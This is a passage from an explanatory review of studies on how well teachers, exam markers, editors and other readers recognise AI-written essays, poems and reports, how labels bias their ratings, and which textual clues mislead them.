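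Both groups were less confident when they answered "AI" than when they answered "student", but their confidence did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. According to the regression results, experienced teachers were about 76% sure on average both when they correctly called a ChatGPT essay AI-written and when they wrongly said this of a student's essay. The 89% of teachers who mistook ChatGPT's weak essay for a student's were 84% sure.

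Suppose experienced teachers with these rates read 1,000 essays, 200 of them written by ChatGPT. They would flag about 76 of ChatGPT's essays (37.8% of 200) and wrongly flag 216 of the students' (27.0% of 800). Only 76 of the 292 flagged essays, or 26%, would be ChatGPT's.

If the teachers had flagged essays at random, 20% of the flagged essays would have been ChatGPT's. A teacher's flag raises the probability that an essay is AI-written to only 26%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to only about 18%.

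The true base rate is unknown and may be lower for essays that an LLM wrote entirely. BBC's *AI can beat university students, study suggests* mentions a survey in which most undergraduates said they used AI to help with essays, but only 5% admitted pasting unedited AI-written text into them. Some students will have been unwilling to admit it. But if 5% of essays were AI-written, only about 7% of the essays that teachers flagged would be AI-written.

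Good students would be falsely accused more often than weak ones. The experienced teachers flagged 37% of the good student essays as AI-written, compared with 17% of the weak ones. In a similar case, the Technical University of Munich rejected a master's applicant's essay partly because it was "too well written", which suggested that an AI had produced it, and a court upheld the decision.

Teachers can look for further evidence, but it isn't always independent. The University of Sydney's *False flags and broken trust* argues that comparing a suspicious essay with AI-written examples, the student's earlier work or the output of several detectors makes matters worse. It says these checks can penalise students who have improved or who write unusually. That goes too far as a general rule, since a large and sudden change in a student's writing is at least a good reason to ask questions, even though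 a student who has learned to write better will produce the same change.

### Other experiments with teachers and lecturers

#### Pairs of short essays

Readers scored higher in *Testing the Ability of Teachers and Students to Differentiate between Essays Generated* (Waltzer, Cox and colleagues, 2023), but they were comparing paragraphs in pairs. In each pair, a student had written one paragraph and ChatGPT the other. The 69 high school teachers and 140 high school students each saw six pairs and had to pick out ChatGPT's paragraph in each.

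The paragraphs were four to six sentences long and explained either why literature matters or what a proverb means. A teacher had his classes write the student paragraphs by hand under supervision to make sure the work was their own. The researchers then corrected spelling, punctuation and simple grammatical errors, which removed a clue that teachers might have used.

The teachers were right 70% of the time and the students 62%. These scores on pairs correspond to about 64% and 59% on single texts, by the conversion formula. They are still higher than the experienced teachers' score in the German-led study, but ChatGPT was imitating a learner in that study, whereas here it was given only the assignment.

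Neither confidence nor experience with ChatGPT predicted who would do well, and English teachers did no better than teachers of other subjects. Readers found it harder to pick out ChatGPT's paragraph when the student's was good, but the difference was small. The average grade of the student paragraphs was 85.5 out of 100 in the pairs readers got right and 86.7 in the pairs they got wrong.

Some student readers were probably better than others. If each had had a 62% chance of judging any pair correctly, only about 6% would have got all six right, but 13% did. The readers may also have noticed that ChatGPT tends to give similar answers to the same prompt, and used this in the later pairs. A teacher with a whole class's essays on one assignment could do the same if several students had used ChatGPT.

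#### Term papers by medical students

Longer texts did not make the task much easier. In *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays*, Doru, Maier and colleagues (2025) gave 22 medical experts and 13 humanities scholars two pairs of German papers on medical topics such as iodine deficiency. Medical students had written one paper in each pair before ChatGPT became widely available. ChatGPT 3.5 wrote the other section by section, with the same title and outline. The readers had a week to tell them apart.

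The readers were right in 48 of 69 decisions, or 70%, with a plausible range from about 58% to 79%. The medical experts scored 72% and the humanities scholars 65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Readers did no better on more familiar topics, judging 68% of those pairs correctly, compared with 72% of the pairs on less familiar ones.

This is surprising, because ChatGPT 3.5 often made factual mistakes and invented sources, which a physician should be able to notice. But only 3 of the 187 reasons readers gave for their decisions concerned errors of content. Readers mostly cited style and structure, saying that the papers they attributed to ChatGPT were repetitive and lacked a common thread. Doru and colleagues also cite a later experiment by Waltzer and colleagues in which 140 college instructors judged 70% of pairs correctly. Knowledge of the subject again made no significant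 difference.

A larger follow-up, *DEDICAITE*, gave each of 295 university teachers from all faculties just one academic text, written by either a student or ChatGPT 4.0. Half of the teachers received detailed instructions on what to look for. Teachers with the instructions were right 66% of the time and those without them 63.8%, which is not a significant difference.

The score of 63.8% is almost exactly what the conversion formula predicts from the 70% that readers scored on pairs. The match is partly luck, because readers made few decisions in the earlier experiment and the later one used a newer version of ChatGPT.

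The teachers in *DEDICAITE* correctly identified 58% of ChatGPT's texts and 72% of the students', which gives a d′ of about 0.79. This is one of the better results for teachers, but it isn't nearly good enough to justify accusing a student. If ChatGPT had written 20% of the texts, about two thirds of those the teachers flagged would be by students.

#### Lecturers and trainees in Germany and elsewhere

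Ramos's review includes two further experiments. Fiedler and Döpke (2025) asked 63 university lecturers to judge excerpts resembling German theses and other academic writing. The lecturers identified 57% of the AI-written texts and 64% of the human ones, for a d′ of about 0.53. Šindlerová and colleagues (2026) gave 60 trainee teachers essays in the style of 17-year-old pupils, and the trainees identified the source correctly 49.9% of the time.

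Ramos also lists an experiment in which 20 university teachers of English had only an estimated 28% chance of recognising a machine translation into Arabic. That figure covers only the machine translations, so the teachers may have been strongly inclined to answer "human" rather than mistaken about what machine translations look like.

| Study | Readers | Format | Correct answers | Equivalent on single texts |
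|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DEDICAITE* | 295 university teachers | Single texts | About 65% | |
| Doru and colleagues | 35 medical experts and humanities scholars | Pairs | 70% | 64% |
| Waltzer and colleagues | 69 high school teachers | Pairs | 70% | 64% |
| Fiedler and Döpke | 63 lecturers | Single texts | About 60% | |
| Waltzer and colleagues | 140 high school students | Pairs | 62% | 59% |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | 200 experienced teachers | Single texts | 55% | |
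| Šindlerová and colleagues | 60 trainee teachers | Single texts | 50% | |
| Fleckenstein and colleagues | 89 trainee teachers | Single texts | 49% | |

Both groups of trainees scored at chance, while working teachers and lecturers scored between 55% and 65% on the scale for single texts. Teaching experience may help, but high school students with none did better than the trainees. In the study of medical papers, readers who had taught for at least five years were right 67% of the time, compared with 75% for those who had taught less or not at all. The differences between the rows may have more to do with the texts than with teaching experience. The trainees in both experiments had to recognise ChatGPT essays written to resemble a pupil's, which is presumably harder than recognising ChatGPT's ordinary prose.

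### The University of Reading exam test

All these teachers knew they were looking for AI-written text. Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues (2024), in *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system*, tested markers who did not know this. In the summer of 2023, they submitted answers by GPT-4 to five psychology exams at the University of Reading in England. The university created accounts for 33 fictitious students, and the researchers entered 63 exam scripts under their names, alongside 1,134 from real students.

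Students took the exams at home, with access to books and the internet, but the rules on academic misconduct forbade them to use AI. Three of the exams required four short answers of up to 200 words each within two and a half hours. The other two required a 1,500-word essay within eight hours.

The researchers made no attempt to disguise GPT-4's writing. They gave it each exam question and asked for an answer of a certain length, with in-text references to the academic literature. GPT-4 tended to make short answers too long and essays too short, so they asked for 160 words and 2,000 words respectively. When an essay was still too short, they told GPT-4 to continue and joined the pieces without smoothing the transitions. When several invented students answered the same question, they just had GPT-4 generate another answer. They removed any reference list at the end and formatted the essays,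 but otherwise changed nothing.

The markers were academic staff and trained PhD students. They did not know whose script they were marking, so they could not compare it with the student's earlier work. The researchers did not ask for the markers' consent, because the university treated the test as a check on the quality of its exams. They explained the test to the markers afterwards and report that they were supportive. The Reddit users whom the Zurich researchers deceived were much less forgiving, but unlike the markers, they were not working for the organisation that approved the test.

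#### Four flags in 63 scripts

Markers flagged 4 of the 63 scripts (6%) for any kind of poor academic practice or misconduct, and mentioned AI in only two cases. All four were short-answer scripts. Markers flagged none of the 17 essays, even though a 1,500-word essay gives them more text to judge. With so few scripts, the true flagging rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 15%.

Markers' ignorance of ChatGPT doesn't explain this. Newspapers were covering it daily, and nearly all the markers who came to the sessions afterwards said they had known about the threat to exams. The department had also told markers to watch for answers that seemed too good to be true, material the course had not covered, and references that didn't support the claims they were cited for.

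But the paper doesn't report how many real students' scripts the same markers flagged, so we can't calculate d′. If they flagged 6% of those as well, they couldn't tell GPT-4's scripts from the students'. If they flagged only 0.5%, their d′ would be about 1, higher than in any of the experiments in the table above. The low hit rate would then mean that the markers had some ability but needed strong evidence before reporting anyone.

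Markers have good reasons to set a high threshold for reporting a student. A report starts a formal case, which takes time and may fail if the student denies everything. One reader who commented on Times Higher Education's *AI exam answers undetected and outperform students at UK campus* (2024) wondered whether markers had left some suspicious scripts unreported because they couldn't prove misconduct or didn't want the extra work. Some markers put exam questions into ChatGPT to compare its answers with suspicious scripts, or tried online detectors. The paper gives no count of unreported suspicions.

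The 94% undetected rate is therefore a good measure of a student's chance of getting away with submitting GPT-4's answers in that department, but not of how well the markers could recognise them. Scarfe and colleagues think real cheats would have a better chance because they would edit the text. That is plausible, though some students would prompt the model less carefully than the researchers did.

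A separate study of British markers also suggests that AI-written work is hard to recognise, even for people who are trying. *Research*, an issue of The Cheat Sheet, a newsletter about academic cheating, quotes the study's conclusion that many markers struggled to tell apart human-written, AI-modified and AI-written assignments.

#### The marks

GPT-4's scripts also got good marks. British universities award a first for marks of 70% or more and an upper second for marks in the 60s. In four of the five exams, GPT-4's median mark fell in one of these two classes and was higher than the students' median. Across all the exams, GPT-4 scored about five percentage points higher than the students, or a little more than half a class. In one first-year exam, the gap was almost a full class. These figures leave out the four scripts that markers flagged, which were too few to change the results much.

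News reports repeated the researchers' statement that AI outperformed students 83.4% of the time. That figure compares groups of scripts. For each exam, the researchers repeatedly drew as many student scripts at random as there were AI scripts, and checked which group had the higher median mark. GPT-4's group did nearly every time in four exams and 19% of the time in the fifth, an average of about 83%. This isn't the chance that a single AI script would beat a student's. A more useful figure is 16%, the share of student scripts that got a higher mark than the median AI script in the same exam.

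The fifth exam was for final-year students. Scarfe and colleagues say the result is consistent with GPT-4 struggling with more abstract reasoning, but they warn against making much of it because that exam included only three AI scripts. Revell, Yeadon and colleagues also found that AI did slightly worse than students, in a test with first-year essays on Old English poetry at Oxford. The AI essays averaged 60 and the students' essays 64, but the difference was not significant.

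The researchers think it very likely that some of the real students also used AI, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. If many students had handed in GPT-4's answers unchanged, the AI scripts would have had little advantage over the rest. Any students who edited its answers may have made them better or worse.

#### How people responded

The University of Reading gave staff and students new advice because of the results, according to its *AI generated exam answers go undetected in real world blind test*. The BBC's *AI exam submissions can go undetected* reports that Scarfe called the findings a "wake-up call" for schools and universities. He also told Times Higher Education that trying to detect AI was the wrong approach, and that universities should teach students to use it ethically. Elizabeth McCrum, who was responsible for education at Reading, said the university should move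 towards assessments closer to what students will do at work, including using AI.

The education writer Stephen Downes did not find the result shocking. He argued that most assessments are basically language tests, in which students take in a lot of language and then produce more of it, so it's natural that a language model does well. This reasonably explains the high marks, but not why so few markers raised concerns, because a marker could give an answer a first and still notice that no student had written it.

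McCrum's proposal may be good for teaching, but it doesn't by itself solve the problem. Scarfe and colleagues point out that a realistic task isn't necessarily a supervised one. A student working at home can have an LLM write a realistic business report as easily as an essay. If the task is meant to show what students can do without AI, someone has to supervise them.

Glasgow University has brought back in-person exams for one course, the BBC reports. Supervision doesn't work for coursework that takes weeks. Fleckenstein and colleagues recommend adding an oral examination to such coursework, so that students have to show they understand what they handed in. The Cheat Sheet reports that some British universities already do this when a detector flags a piece of work. The researchers it quotes expect so many flags that they would rather replace the written assignment with an oral examination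 from the start. This would take a lot of staff time, but no teacher would have to decide from the prose alone whether a student had cheated.

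## Do evaluators give AI-written text higher marks?

Markers at the University of Reading gave GPT-4's exam scripts higher marks on average than students', and the consulting managers preferred briefs that analysts had revised with ChatGPT. But the Swedish clinicians gave low ratings to advice they thought an AI had written. These results are compatible, because LLMs may write better or worse than people do, and evaluators may also mark a text down because they think an AI wrote it, whether or not one did.

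Researchers measure the effect of a text's true source by hiding who wrote it, and the effect of its believed source by showing different people the same text under different labels. A study that does neither is hard to interpret. For example, Sun and colleagues found that radiologists preferred report summaries by other radiologists to summaries by GPT-4. *Evaluation of GPT-4's Chest X-Ray Impression Generation* points out that they didn't make clear whether the radiologists knew which summaries were GPT-4's. In that paper's own experiment, radiologists gave higher ratings to summaries they believed were human-written, so prejudice against AI could explain some of the earlier result.

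### Poems with and without labels

Porter and Machery (2024), in *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry*, tested whether readers can identify AI-written poems and whether they rate them higher. They chose five short poems by each of ten poets, including Shakespeare, Whitman and T.S. Eliot, and used the first five poems that ChatGPT 3.5 wrote in each poet's style. In one experiment, 1,634 people each read ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT, and correctly judged whether a person or ChatGPT had written them 46.6% of the time.

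In the other experiment, 696 people rated poems for 14 qualities such as beauty, rhythm and originality. According to Nature Asia's press release on the study, people who knew nothing about the authors rated ChatGPT's poems above those by human poets. Other participants read a label, sometimes false, saying whether an AI or a person had written the poems. Those who read that it was an AI gave lower ratings for 13 of the qualities than those who read that it was a person, whoever the real author was.

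Porter and Machery think people preferred ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand. In *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, Davis (2024) accepts this explanation but doesn't think the result is much to ChatGPT's credit. About 90% of the participants read poetry a few times a year or less, and most of the ten poets are difficult. Davis suggests that Longfellow or Robert Frost might have done better. He also noticed that one of ChatGPT's Chaucer poems is the opening of the *Canterbury Tales*, and that one of its Dickinson poems begins with a whole stanza by Dickinson.

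Readers preferred easy verse long before LLMs existed. Davis cites an experiment that the critic I.A. Richards described in 1929. Students judged thirteen poems without knowing who wrote them, and many praised sentimental or bombastic verse and disliked a sonnet by John Donne. The ratings of ChatGPT's poems probably show what casual readers enjoy rather than what a poetry editor would publish.

### ChatGPT's essays and students' essays

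One of the first large blind comparisons, *A large-scale comparison of human-written versus ChatGPT-generated essays* (Herbold, Hautli-Janisz and colleagues, 2023), used school essays on 90 topics, such as whether newspapers will become a thing of the past. The students were learning English and had posted their essays on a forum where native speakers give feedback. The researchers asked ChatGPT for two essays of about 200 words on each topic, one using GPT-3.5 and one using GPT-4.

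The evaluators were 111 secondary school teachers taking an online course about ChatGPT. Nearly all rated six randomly chosen essays without knowing the source, which gave 658 ratings of 270 essays. They used seven criteria based on a German state's guidelines for marking essays, each scored from 0 to 6.

| Criterion | Students | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic and completeness | 3.58 | 4.24 | 4.54 |
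| Logic and composition | 3.64 | 4.29 | 4.64 |
| Expressiveness and comprehensiveness | 3.42 | 3.90 | 4.23 |
| Language mastery | 3.90 | 5.03 | 5.25 |
| Complexity | 3.72 | 4.20 | 4.60 |
| Vocabulary and text linking | 3.78 | 4.41 | 4.81 |
| Language constructs | 3.80 | 4.47 | 4.73 |
| Average | 3.69 | 4.36 | 4.68 |

Both models beat the students on every criterion. GPT-4's lead was large, ranging from 0.88 to 1.43 standard deviations. The students' essays averaged 339 words and ChatGPT's about 250, so length can't explain the lead.

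GPT-4's lead was greatest for language mastery, as one would expect when the students are still learning English. But it also led by an average of 0.92 points on the first three criteria, which mostly concern content, compared with 1.05 on the other four. So correct grammar was not its only advantage, unless fluent English also made the teachers think better of the arguments. The researchers could have tested this by correcting the students' English and having other teachers rate the corrected essays.

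Herbold and colleagues accept that essays by native speakers or university graduates would have narrowed the gap. They argue that the students' essays were probably better than most learners' because native speakers had helped revise them. That depends on whether the study used the revised versions, since students usually post drafts to get feedback.

The teachers may also have guessed the source of some essays. They had just heard a 45-minute lecture on ChatGPT, and all of ChatGPT's essays began their final section with "In conclusion". Such guesses may affect marks even when evaluators aren't told who wrote a text.

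### Personal statements and recommendation letters

Applications are a harder test for an LLM because they should describe a particular person, though researchers usually give the model that person's story. *Death of the Personal Statement* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) had ChatGPT 4.0 write personal statements from summaries of ones that people had submitted to medical schools in 2019. Seventeen people who read such applications rated 309 statements on a seven-point scale. ChatGPT's averaged 5.02 and the applicants' 4.67, a difference of a little over a quarter of a standard deviation. The readers identified the author correctly 56% of the time.

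The applicants supplied the experiences and motives in these statements, so ChatGPT only had to present them. Readers slightly preferred its presentation, but this doesn't show that ChatGPT could write a better statement for an applicant who gave it no such material.

Ramos counts two other studies, both with surgeons as the evaluators, among those in which evaluators often thought the AI-written documents were better. In one, by Karakash and colleagues, eight spine surgery faculty and fellows read personal statements for advanced training posts. In the other, 20 oral and maxillofacial surgeons read full-length manuscripts. *Can ChatGPT Fool the Match?*, however, found no significant difference between the ratings of AI-written and human-written statements for plastic surgery training.

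The gap was larger for recommendation letters. In *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, experienced faculty members rated letters for doctors applying for specialist training. On a five-point scale, AI-written letters averaged 4.14 and traditional ones 3.29.

### When human writers get the higher marks

Human-written text has also scored higher in some of these comparisons. In *Comparison of an AI-Generated Case Report With a Human-Written Case Report*, Pinto, Noronha and colleagues (2024) asked someone with ten years of medical experience to write up an unusual case of joint pain linked to an underactive thyroid. The researchers gave ChatGPT the same patient details and used its eleventh attempt. Twenty-two reviewers then scored both reports out of 10 on eight criteria.

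The human report had the higher average on all eight criteria, by between 0.3 and 1.1 points. The gap was largest for bringing out the nuances of the case (7.8 against 6.7) and smallest for accuracy. This consistency is weaker evidence than it seems, because there was only one report of each kind and the same people scored all the criteria. Only two of the differences were statistically significant, and neither would remain significant after a standard correction for eight comparisons. Twelve reviewers also recognised ChatGPT's report, which could have lowered their scores for it.

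In *Can AI write reports like a radiologist?*, radiologists' reports on scans of the lower spine scored significantly higher than LLMs' reports for clinical relevance, findings and structure.

The results clearly depend partly on the skill of the human writers. Herbold and colleagues compared ChatGPT with language learners, while the case report and the spine reports came from medical professionals. The trainers who wrote refusal emails for Wilson and Rose also outscored ChatGPT. But professionals don't always score higher. In *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?*, raters preferred GPT-4's titles to those that leading medical journals had published in 2000. In *ChatGPT-4 and Human Researchers Are Equal in Writing Scientific Introduction Sections* (Sikander, Baker and colleagues, 2023), eight assessors compared 18 introductions by GPT-4 with the published ones and rated the two sets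 about equally.

Titles and introductions follow strong conventions, and a writer can do well by following them competently. In other tasks, good prose can fail to hide a mistake. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave students' physics essays an average of 66.2 and AI-written ones 66.4. For computer code, students averaged 64.3 out of 70 and AI averaged 40.7. Coding is now one of the things LLMs do best, so the low marks for code probably reflect the models tested more than current ones.

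The choice of judges and criteria can reverse a result. In the study by Sun and colleagues, radiologists found summaries written by other radiologists more coherent and less likely to cause harm than GPT-4's, while the doctors who had ordered the scans found GPT-4's better on both measures. A rubric with four criteria for language will also favour a fluent writer more than a rubric that scores originality or first-hand knowledge.

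Newer models have mostly done better. Herbold and colleagues found that GPT-4 outscored GPT-3.5 on all seven criteria, though only three differences were significant. By 2026, urologists rated Claude's and Gemini's abstracts about as highly as human ones. The cases in which professionals beat ChatGPT in 2024 are therefore a poor guide to how current models would do.

### The editors who preferred "human" articles

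*Artificial intelligence generated editorials in radiology* shows how strongly evaluators' ratings can follow their beliefs about who wrote a text. Ozkara, Boutet and colleagues collected 16 editorials from eight journals and had GPT-4 write another 16 from summaries of them. Six experienced editors first read the articles one at a time, rated each from 1 to 5 on several measures, and then said whether a person or an AI had written it. Afterwards they saw the articles in pairs and chose which one GPT-4 had written and which one a journal should publish.

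Editors rated GPT-4's articles slightly higher on most measures. But they also gave higher ratings in most categories to the articles they believed were human-written. In the paired test, editors chose to publish the article they thought was human-written 82% of the time.

The researchers describe this as a bias in favour of human authors. But the editors, like the Swedish clinicians, guessed the source, so they may have attributed an article to a person because they found it better. The medical school readers seem to have done this, since they were more likely to attribute a statement to a person if they had scored it highly. Researchers have to assign the labels themselves to rule this out.

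### The same text under different labels

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a 1947 French book that tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They selected 30 of the versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite Queneau's plainest version in each of those styles, for example as a sonnet or in Cockney dialect.

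Each of 556 people saw five pairs of passages and chose the passage in each pair that better matched the intended style. The researchers randomly assigned them to see no labels, correct labels or swapped labels. They also gave the same task to 13 LLMs.

| Labels | People choosing GPT-4's passage | LLMs choosing GPT-4's passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

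Without labels, people slightly preferred GPT-4's passages. Correct labels removed that preference, lowering GPT-4's share by 7.5 percentage points. Haverals and Martin measure the bias as the difference between swapped and correct labels, which is larger, at 13.7 points for people.

The radiology editors chose the article they believed was human 82% of the time. Much of that preference probably came from editors deciding that the better article was the human one, because labels alone had only a modest effect in this experiment. Averaged over the two groups with labels, people chose whichever passage was labelled human about 57% of the time. However, the tasks were very different, and editors may care more about authorship than other readers do.

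Even the 13.7 points may be too high as a measure of prejudice against AI. The labels named Queneau, so people may have been deferring to a famous writer. Haverals and Martin repeated the experiment with neutral labels and found the same bias, but they tested only LLMs in those repeats.

Universities and employers can't avoid the problem by having an LLM do the marking. In this experiment the LLMs' bias was 34.3 points, two and a half times people's. In the physics study, LLMs gave AI-written essays lower marks than human-written ones under nearly all conditions, although the human markers had rated the essays equally.

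#### How large is the penalty?

Most experiments that test AI labels on fiction and poetry find that the label lowers ratings slightly. Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds* describes 16 experiments that Raj, Berg and Seamans ran with 27,000 people in 2023 and 2024. Everyone read creative writing by ChatGPT, but only some were told that an AI was involved. Those who were told gave ratings that were 6.2% lower on average. Giving the AI human qualities or presenting the work as a collaboration did not reliably reduce this effect.

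*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for labelling a story as AI-written. In the experiment, 254 Americans read a story of about 200 words by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a label naming a human author, a label naming Claude, or no label. On a seven-point scale, the average rating was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the Claude label and 4.37 with no label. The rating was therefore 4% lower with the Claude label than with the human one, which is close to the figure from the 16 larger experiments. With so few readers, the data are consistent with a penalty of that size, no penalty, or a slight advantage for the AI label. The low rating for unlabelled stories counts somewhat against the idea that readers simply dislike AI.

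The label had a large effect on one judgement, how long the story had taken to write. Readers estimated about 148 minutes if they thought a person was the author and 6 minutes if they thought Claude was. The consulting managers had also lowered their estimates of analysts' hours when they learned that the analysts had used ChatGPT. Readers who thought a story had taken longer enjoyed it more, but this may be because people assume that a story they like took a lot of work.

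The penalty for labelling text as AI-written may disappear when the text is practical advice. In *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (2026), people rated the overall quality of AI-written relationship advice above that of human advice, whichever source the label named. However, 31% of participants failed a check on whether they remembered the task, so many may have paid little attention to the labels.

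Admissions officers seem to penalise essays they suspect of being AI-written. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* reports that officers gave markedly lower scores to essays they considered "very likely" AI-written. An automated evaluation also scored these essays lower, but by less. This suggests that the essays were somewhat weaker and that suspicion lowered their marks further, although the officers may have noticed faults that the automated evaluation missed.

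### What do higher marks mean?

If evaluators who don't know the source give AI-written text higher marks, they may be rewarding polish that is no longer evidence about the writer. For example, faculty rated the traditional recommendation letters 3.63 for the stronger applicants and 2.85 for the weaker ones, but rated the AI-written letters 4.13 and 4.17. An admissions committee could have learned something about the applicants from the quality of the traditional letters, but not from the quality of the AI-written ones, though the letters' contents might still have distinguished the applicants.

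Ramos argues that polish should never have counted as evidence. Applicants who could pay for an editor had an advantage long before ChatGPT, and LLMs give others cheap access to the same help. Cournoyea, Freeman and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the personal statement in the AI era*, note that personal statements already predicted academic performance inconsistently. If so, medical schools lose less information than they might think when applicants use LLMs.

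Higher marks can also mean that the AI-written text is better. The teachers in the study by Herbold and colleagues used criteria from official guidelines, and they rated ChatGPT's essays higher for logic and coverage of the topic as well as for grammar. Anyone who disputes their marks should be able to say which criterion they misapplied, and authorship was not one of the criteria. Readers also often have no interest in the writer's ability. Someone who needs relationship advice wants good advice, and a better title for a paper helps everyone who searches for it.

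Both interpretations can be true of the same essay. GPT-4's essay may be better than a student's, but a teacher who marks it learns nothing about what the student can do. The mark is misleading only if someone uses it to judge the person who handed in the text. For a radiology report or a piece of advice, the quality of the text is what matters, though evaluators have to check that it is correct as well as readable.

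Marking down whatever looks AI-written doesn't make the marks informative again. The radiology editors correctly identified GPT-4's editorial in only 70% of the pairs. If they preferred the editorial they thought was human-written just as strongly when they were wrong, then in about a quarter of all pairs they chose GPT-4's editorial over a person's because they had mixed up the two.

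## Why do readers guess wrong, and why do they feel sure?

Detectors and statistical models can tell apart many AI-written and human-written texts that readers confuse, so the texts must contain clues to their source. Readers either miss these clues or trust the wrong ones. The most detailed evidence that they trust the wrong ones comes from *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, 2023), which reports six experiments with 4,600 participants.

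### Profiles for work, lodging and dating

The experiments used self-descriptions of 30 to 90 words. The researchers collected real profiles from the freelance marketplace Guru, the dating site OkCupid and Airbnb, then trained OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 further on these profiles and had the models write new ones.

In the three main experiments, 4,000 Americans read 12 or 16 profiles each, half of them AI-written, and rated each one on a five-point scale from "definitely AI-generated" to "definitely human-written". They were right 50% to 52% of the time. Accuracy was no different for the half of participants in the dating experiment who could earn a $3 bonus for getting at least nine of 12 right, or for the half in the job experiment who learned after every answer whether it was correct.

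Halfway through, participants explained one of their judgements. They mentioned content in 40% of explanations, grammar in 28% and tone in 24%. Many took family details and a warm tone as signs of a person, and generic or monotonous writing as a sign of AI. Some participants expected AI to make grammar mistakes, while others expected people to.

People often don't know why they made a judgement, so Jakesch and colleagues also inferred from participants' answers which clues they used. They measured about 180 features of the profiles, mostly by computer, and paid 1,300 other people to mark profiles that seemed nonsensical, repetitive or ungrammatical. They narrowed these down to 15 features and fitted two statistical models, one to predict which profiles participants would suspect were AI-written and the other to predict which ones really were. A feature is a good clue if it raises both predictions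 or lowers both.

| Feature of the profile | Readers took it as a sign of | It was really a sign of |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsensical content | AI | AI |
| Repetition | AI | AI |
| Conversational words | A person | A person |
| Grammatical problems | AI | A person |
| Long words | AI | A person |
| Unusual word pairs | AI | A person |
| Contractions such as "I'm" | A person | AI |
| First-person pronouns | A person | Neither |
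| Family words | A person | Neither |
| Talk of the past | A person | Neither |

Only three of the 15 features were good clues. Four pointed the wrong way, and most of the others were unrelated to who wrote the profile. The models' training helps explain this. Real hosts and daters write "I" and mention their families, so models trained on their profiles do too.

So far this was only a correlation between the profiles' features and readers' answers. To test it, Jakesch and colleagues used models of readers' judgements to pick out AI-written profiles that people should take for human, text they describe as "more human than human", and showed them to about 600 new participants. These participants judged 65.7% of the selected profiles to be human, compared with 51.7% of the profiles written by people.

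The result shows that readers' mistakes are predictable, but it is weaker evidence that the features in the table cause them. The selection depended on those features alone in only one of the three tests. In the other two, a language model trained on readers' answers did some or all of the selecting, and its choices may have depended on something else.

### Agreement without accuracy

Readers who rely on the same false clue will agree with one another even when they are wrong. Suppose a language model wrote 50 of 100 profiles, people wrote the other 50, and 25 profiles of each kind mention a family. If every reader calls the profiles that mention a family human and the rest AI-written, the readers agree about all 100 profiles but are right about only 50. If 30 of the AI-written profiles and 20 of the human ones mention a family, the readers still agree about all 100 but are right about only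 40.

Readers who follow the same bad rule agree with each other more often than readers who are guessing, so agreement helps to tell the two apart. In the profile experiments, Fleiss' κ was 0.07, where zero means chance agreement. With thousands of participants, that much agreement is very unlikely to be due to chance. The readers' slight ability doesn't explain it either, because an accuracy of 52% would by itself produce a κ of only about 0.002.

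Participants agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance. A κ of 0.07 means that two people who judged the same profile gave the same answer about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Stanford HAI's *Was this written by a human or AI?* (2023), an article based on an interview with Hancock, is therefore wrong to summarise the result as "Low Accuracy, High Agreement". A model based on the 15 features predicted only 57.6% of participants' answers correctly. Participants did rely on some of the same false clues, but most of the variation in their answers was personal or random.

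False clues may have lowered readers' accuracy by three or four percentage points, but the good clues, nonsense and repetition, were weak to begin with. Judging by how often individuals marked each kind of profile, one person relying only on those two clues would have been right about 55% of the time. Jakesch and colleagues put the figure at 58.8% and argue that the false clues lowered accuracy to chance, but their figure is too high for a single reader because it combines the marks of two or three people per profile.

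The urologists who judged research abstracts, by contrast, agreed with one another no more often than expected by chance. Combining several readers' judgments helps if the readers have some ability and their errors are independent, because those errors partly cancel out. Readers who rely on the same false clue can all make the same mistake, so even a unanimous panel may be wrong.

### Which of the usual clues work?

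Readers in other studies say that AI-written text is smooth, grammatically flawless, vague and lacking in concrete detail. Each description is sometimes accurate, but readers don't always draw the right conclusion from it.

In a study by Milička and colleagues, Czech readers compared passages by GPT-4o with passages by people. They tended to assume that the passage that was easier to read was the human one, but they found GPT-4o's passage easier in about 70% of pairs. Anyone who always chose the easier passage as the human one would have been right only about 30% of the time. Participants who got no feedback were still right 55% of the time, so other clues must have helped them. They expected AI to write formal, static and tightly connected prose, and they did better when GPT-4o's passage fitted this description.

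Readers of ChatGPT's poems did slightly worse than chance, as Davis notes, perhaps because they too credited a person with the easier text.

Flawless grammar is weak evidence that an LLM wrote a text. The people who marked the online profiles found grammatical problems in 14.8% of the AI-written ones and 19.6% of the human ones. If half of all profiles are AI-written, a profile without grammatical problems has about a 51% chance of being AI-written. The clue also disappears if someone asks the LLM to include mistakes, as Kovács did with GPT-4's restaurant reviews.

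Vagueness is a more useful clue when the LLM has nothing specific to write about. Scientists noticed it in abstracts for which ChatGPT had made up the results, but readers could barely recognise personal statements that ChatGPT had based on applicants' own experiences. Among the Czech readers who got feedback, accuracy was higher when GPT-4o's passage was more general than the person's. But generality was the only one of eight stylistic measures significantly related to that group's accuracy, and only barely (p = .044), so the result may be due to chance.

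What a clue indicates also depends on the model. Contractions pointed to AI in the profile experiments, where the models imitated casual writing, but ordinary chatbots often avoid them. The trainers who judged refusal emails took contractions as a sign of a human writer and did well.

### Writers who expected a detector

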